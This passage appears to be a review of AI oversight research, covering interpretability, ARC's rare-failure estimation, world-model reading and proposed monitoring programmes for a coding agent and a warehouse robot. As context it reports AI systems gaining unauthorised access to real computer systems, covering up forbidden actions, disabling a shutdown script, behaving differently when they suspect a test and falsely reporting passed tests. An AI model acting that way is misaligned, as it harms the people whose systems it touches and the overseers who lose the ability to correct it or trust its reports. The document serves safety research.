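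Anthropic's interpretability team has also turned towards present-day problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team's main aim used to be to fully understand how networks work. It now concentrates on detecting misbehaviour that a model does not put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise.

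One reason is that written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that AI systems have already attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey notes that investigations of such incidents often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. That could be a belief about whether the target was real or a prediction about what the attack would do.

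ZURB's *You can see inside the model now. You still can't trust it* cites Tom McGrath of the interpretability company Goodfire, who warns that something can be present in a model even if interpretability tools don't show it, and that an audit needs more of a guarantee. This is a serious objection to using these tools to declare a model safe. It matters less for investigating a known incident, where a tool that finds the cause half the time is still useful.

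### Failures too rare to appear in tests

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is looking for something closer to a guarantee. Paul Christiano, who has returned to lead it, writes in *Returning to ARC* that it plans to find mechanistic explanations of what networks do and use them to detect and correct misalignment. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets the more specific goal of understanding a network's outputs better than anyone could by running it on random inputs.

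4o4 AI's summary of the post gives an example. Suppose a catastrophe happens only when three independent conditions are met, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of all three is 10⁻¹⁸, so testers would need about 10¹⁸ trials to expect to see the catastrophe once. Someone who understood how the network worked could estimate the probability of each condition separately, with about three million samples each, and multiply the results. But that understanding has to be right. If the three conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

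The Alignment Research Center conjectures that knowing a network's structure always makes it possible to match random sampling. Developers could then estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and train it until the estimate was acceptably small, according to the center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*.

*ARC's research agenda*, by a mathematician moving into AI safety, praises the mathematics but finds the benefit for safety unclear. *Low probability estimation* reports that, in early experiments, methods that used a network's internals beat simple random sampling, but ARC has since moved to theoretical work on much simpler networks with random weights. ARC's plan also needs a mathematical function that scores how good a model's outputs, or the resulting states of the world, are. To score a command, the function has to account for what the command will do, so ARC's method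 would still need a good transition model from somewhere else.

The case for funding it anyway is that nothing else in this section deals directly with failures too rare to test for. In his introduction to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), Rob Wiblin calls the center's work a backup plan in case today's methods completely fail. One reason to want a backup, from Christiano's lectures, is that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* estimates that only one to ten people work on this approach full time, so it could grow a lot without taking much from other research.

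### Reading everything a system knows

Thane Ruthenis argues in *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* that researchers should concentrate on an AI's world model, which seems to mean both its beliefs and its transition model. Ruthenis claims that perfect insight into the world model would be enough for alignment, and would be easier to achieve than perfect insight that also covered the AI's goals and reasoning.

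There are two main arguments that people could interpret an AI's world model. First, if the most efficient ways of dividing up the world depend on the world itself, different minds should arrive at similar concepts, so an AI's concepts should make sense to people. Second, many parts of an AI have to use its knowledge, so that knowledge should be in a consistent format they can all read. Researchers who worked out the format could then interpret the whole world model at once.

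Learning a system's beliefs doesn't reveal its goals, though. To get around this, researchers could extract the world model and build a new agent on it, with goals they choose. Ruthenis's *Research Agenda* goes further and proposes building standalone world models from the start. Ruthenis intends the work for a future in which alignment is extremely difficult and people get only one try.

Experiments so far give limited evidence that existing networks contain a separate, consistently formatted world model. The Sokoban agent DRC has a recognisable set of weights for extending routes, but its predictions are mixed with its preferences. Truth probes for language models often fail when the kind of lie changes, which would be unexpected if a model stored all its beliefs in one easily readable format.

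In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire reported results that make understanding whole networks look more achievable. Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* describes the work and the reactions to it. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) had one main function. Only 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata argues that mapping the whole network may be easier than looking for one vague concept such as deception, because each explanation narrows the possible explanations of the neurons around it.

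Mowshowitz considers this important work but thinks some people have overstated it, partly because the 90% is not directly comparable with the much lower figures from earlier research. For oversight, knowing what each neuron responds to is also far from knowing how thousands of them combine to predict the effect of a command. But if the results hold up, researchers have a better reason to look for a language model's transition model than they had when Nanda's team gave up on reverse-engineering.

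### Building a transition model that people can read

Other researchers would rather build the separation into the system. In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system with no goals of its own. One part would produce theories about how the world works, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. People could ask it how likely it is that another agent's proposed action would cause harm.

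Guaranteed safe AI, which David Dalrymple and colleagues set out in 2024, has three parts. A mathematical world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the AI will meet the specification if the world model is right.

The last condition is the weak point. If locked gates never broke in the world model, the verifier could correctly prove that Robot B was safe while the real robot kept breaking them. Nobody has a mathematical model of everything a general-purpose coding agent might affect. Supporters can answer that people can at least examine the assumptions in an explicit model, and that a machine with a limited job needs only a limited model.

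Engineers who have to justify the use of autonomous machines face the same problem. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, distinguishes predicting what will probably happen from having good reason to be confident that a machine will stay acceptably safe. A car tested in clear weather has to detect when visibility is getting worse and determine how that affects safe driving. Zou points out that current world models usually don't represent such assumptions and limits explicitly.

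Zou also wants models that capture causes as well as correlations. For example, human drivers slow down in fog, so their records might show only slightly more crashes in fog. A model that learned this correlation would badly underestimate the danger of driving through fog at full speed.

A stronger objection to this approach is that companies already use language agents that don't work this way, and may not wait for safer designs. Engineers can partly address this by adding a separately tested simulator to a language agent, but that would not make the agent's own expectations readable.

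### A programme for a coding agent

Suppose a company has a coding agent that edits files, runs commands and reports on its work. The company can fund one research team, which could either get better at detecting lies and test awareness or train probes for what the agent expects its commands to do. The table shows what each approach would detect if it worked perfectly. It also includes a third option, running each command first in a disposable copy of the system, which doesn't require reading anything inside the agent.

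| What happens | Lie and test-awareness detection | Probe for expected effects | Trial run in a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent knowingly deletes customer records and says so | Misses it | Detects it | Detects the loss, but not that the agent expected it |
| The agent deletes the records thinking they are temporary files | Misses it | Misses it | Detects it |
| The agent says the tests passed when it knows they failed | Detects it | Misses it | Misses it, unless someone also runs the tests |
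| The agent behaves well only because it thinks it is in a test | Detects that it suspects a test | Misses it | Misses it |

The first row is realistic. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic attributes the incidents to poor operational security, but also to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. A lie detector can't assess such a model until the model makes a statement.

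Even so, the team should start with lies and test awareness. If the agent behaves differently when it suspects a test, every other safety test of it becomes harder to interpret, and it isn't obvious whether the results make the agent look safer or less safe than it is. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, reports that models that often reasoned about what a test was for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, though one might have expected the opposite. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use. OpenAI's experiments suggest that what a model thinks a test is measuring helps explain the difference between its behavior in tests and in real use, so detecting only that the model suspects a test may not be enough to correct the results.

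The team should also try the methods that take the least effort first. Nanda and colleagues investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro, while solving maths problems, sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down, even after a request to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. The researchers didn't need to look at any activations to test this. They told the model that shutdown took priority, and it then always complied.

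Lie detection will still produce a lot of work for people. Suppose one report in 1,000 is a lie, and a detector catches 70% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of honest reports. Out of 10,000 reports, it catches 7 of the 10 lies and flags about 100 honest ones, so only about one alarm in 15 is real. Someone then has to work out which alarms are real, often without any way to check what the agent believed. By contrast, if a probe for expected effects flags a command, an engineer can usually find out what the command does by running it in a copy of the environment.

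That is a reason to give expected effects a smaller project now, even though the trial run already prevents many accidents. Some actions have no realistic copy. If an agent emails a customer, for instance, the effect depends on how a person reacts. The project could go as follows:

1. Researchers give the agent unfamiliar commands with documentation, and make the documentation wrong in half the cases.
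2. They record the agent's activations just before it runs each command, and train a simple probe to recover the effect it has reason to expect.
3. They test the probe on commands where the agent has good reason to distrust the documentation, such as a note that the page is out of date. A probe that only recovers the documentation's wording will fail here.
4. They compare the probe with asking the agent directly and with a second model that reads only the transcript.
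5. They change the agent's activations along the probe's direction and see whether it still runs the command.

Nanda's team checks after about two weeks whether an exploratory project has produced anything useful. The same check would suit this project, though two weeks may be tight. If the probe recovers the agent's mistaken expectations better than simple questions do, and changing an expectation changes what the agent does, the company should move more of its effort to the probe. If asking the agent works just as well, the company should rely on questions and keep the probe for cases in which the agent might lie.

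### A programme for a robot with a learned simulator

For a warehouse robot that uses a learned simulator to search for its next move, research should usually focus first on rollout faithfulness, which is how well the simulator's predictions match what happens. Engineers know which part of the system is the simulator, the robot chooses its moves from the simulator's predictions, and a day's work produces thousands of outcomes to check those predictions against. If the simulator is badly wrong, reading the robot's beliefs about its surroundings perfectly won't prevent an accident.

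The engineers could start with latent rollout consistency, which needs no labels. They should then probe for specific predicted events, such as a collision or a falling box, and check how often each one happens. Since damage is rare in ordinary work, they would have to stage near misses with cheap shelves and empty boxes.

This programme would catch a robot with Robot B's fault, but could miss danger that comes from something the robot can't see. Suppose most gates of a certain kind are locked, but the robot believes they are usually unlocked. Rollouts that start from the correct state will look excellent, but the robot will break many more gates than it expects.

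Research on beliefs about hidden state should therefore come second, starting with facts engineers can label in a test area, such as which gates are locked or whether someone is standing behind a shelf. Engineers should also test whether the robot recognises a faulty sensor.

For some robots, research should put beliefs ahead of the transition model. If a robot makes a few simple, well-tested movements in a building full of people it can't always see, its main risk is a false belief about where they are. Beliefs also deserve more attention in a robot that, like DreamerV3, acts without searching. Running its policy in an outside simulator could show the consequences of its actions.

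Neither programme would show whether the robot accepts damage it correctly foresees. To find out, the engineers have to compare the predicted outcomes of the plan it chose with those of the plans it rejected. If it rejected a slightly slower route with no predicted damage, the fault is probably in its reward.

### When a language model plans and a simulator predicts

The warehouse robot could instead use a language model to propose plans and a learned simulator to predict their results. The predictions are easy to find and check, so the simulator's faithfulness should still come first. But the overseer now has two systems that may disagree about the present as well as the future. The language model might read a note and believe that a gate is unlocked, while the simulator starts from a camera image in which the gate looks locked. The simulator's prediction could then be accurate for a locked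 gate but useless for a plan that assumes the gate is unlocked.

Engineers should therefore log what passes between the language model and the simulator before they try to read every belief in the language model. They can check that the simulator received the plan the robot is about to carry out, and that both parts started from the same facts. They should also log predictions that the language model requested but didn't use. If the simulator gives random results and predicts damage 90% of the time, a planner that runs the simulator ten times has about a 65% chance of getting at least one prediction without damage, and an overseer who saw only that prediction might approve the plan.

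Engineers also need to know whether the simulator's predictions affect the planner's choice. In a test area, they can replace a harmless prediction with one that shows a broken gate and see whether the planner picks another route. If it usually doesn't, the simulator can still serve as a safety filter, but it provides little evidence about why the robot acts as it does. Research on the language model's own expectations then becomes more valuable, because the planner probably relies on those instead.

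Lie detection also matters in a system where a language model describes a simulator's predictions to a person, because the language model might report that a route is safe after the simulator has predicted a collision. An overseer with access to the log can check the report against the prediction without a probe. If the two disagree, a probe can help the overseer find out whether the language model misread the prediction or lied about it.
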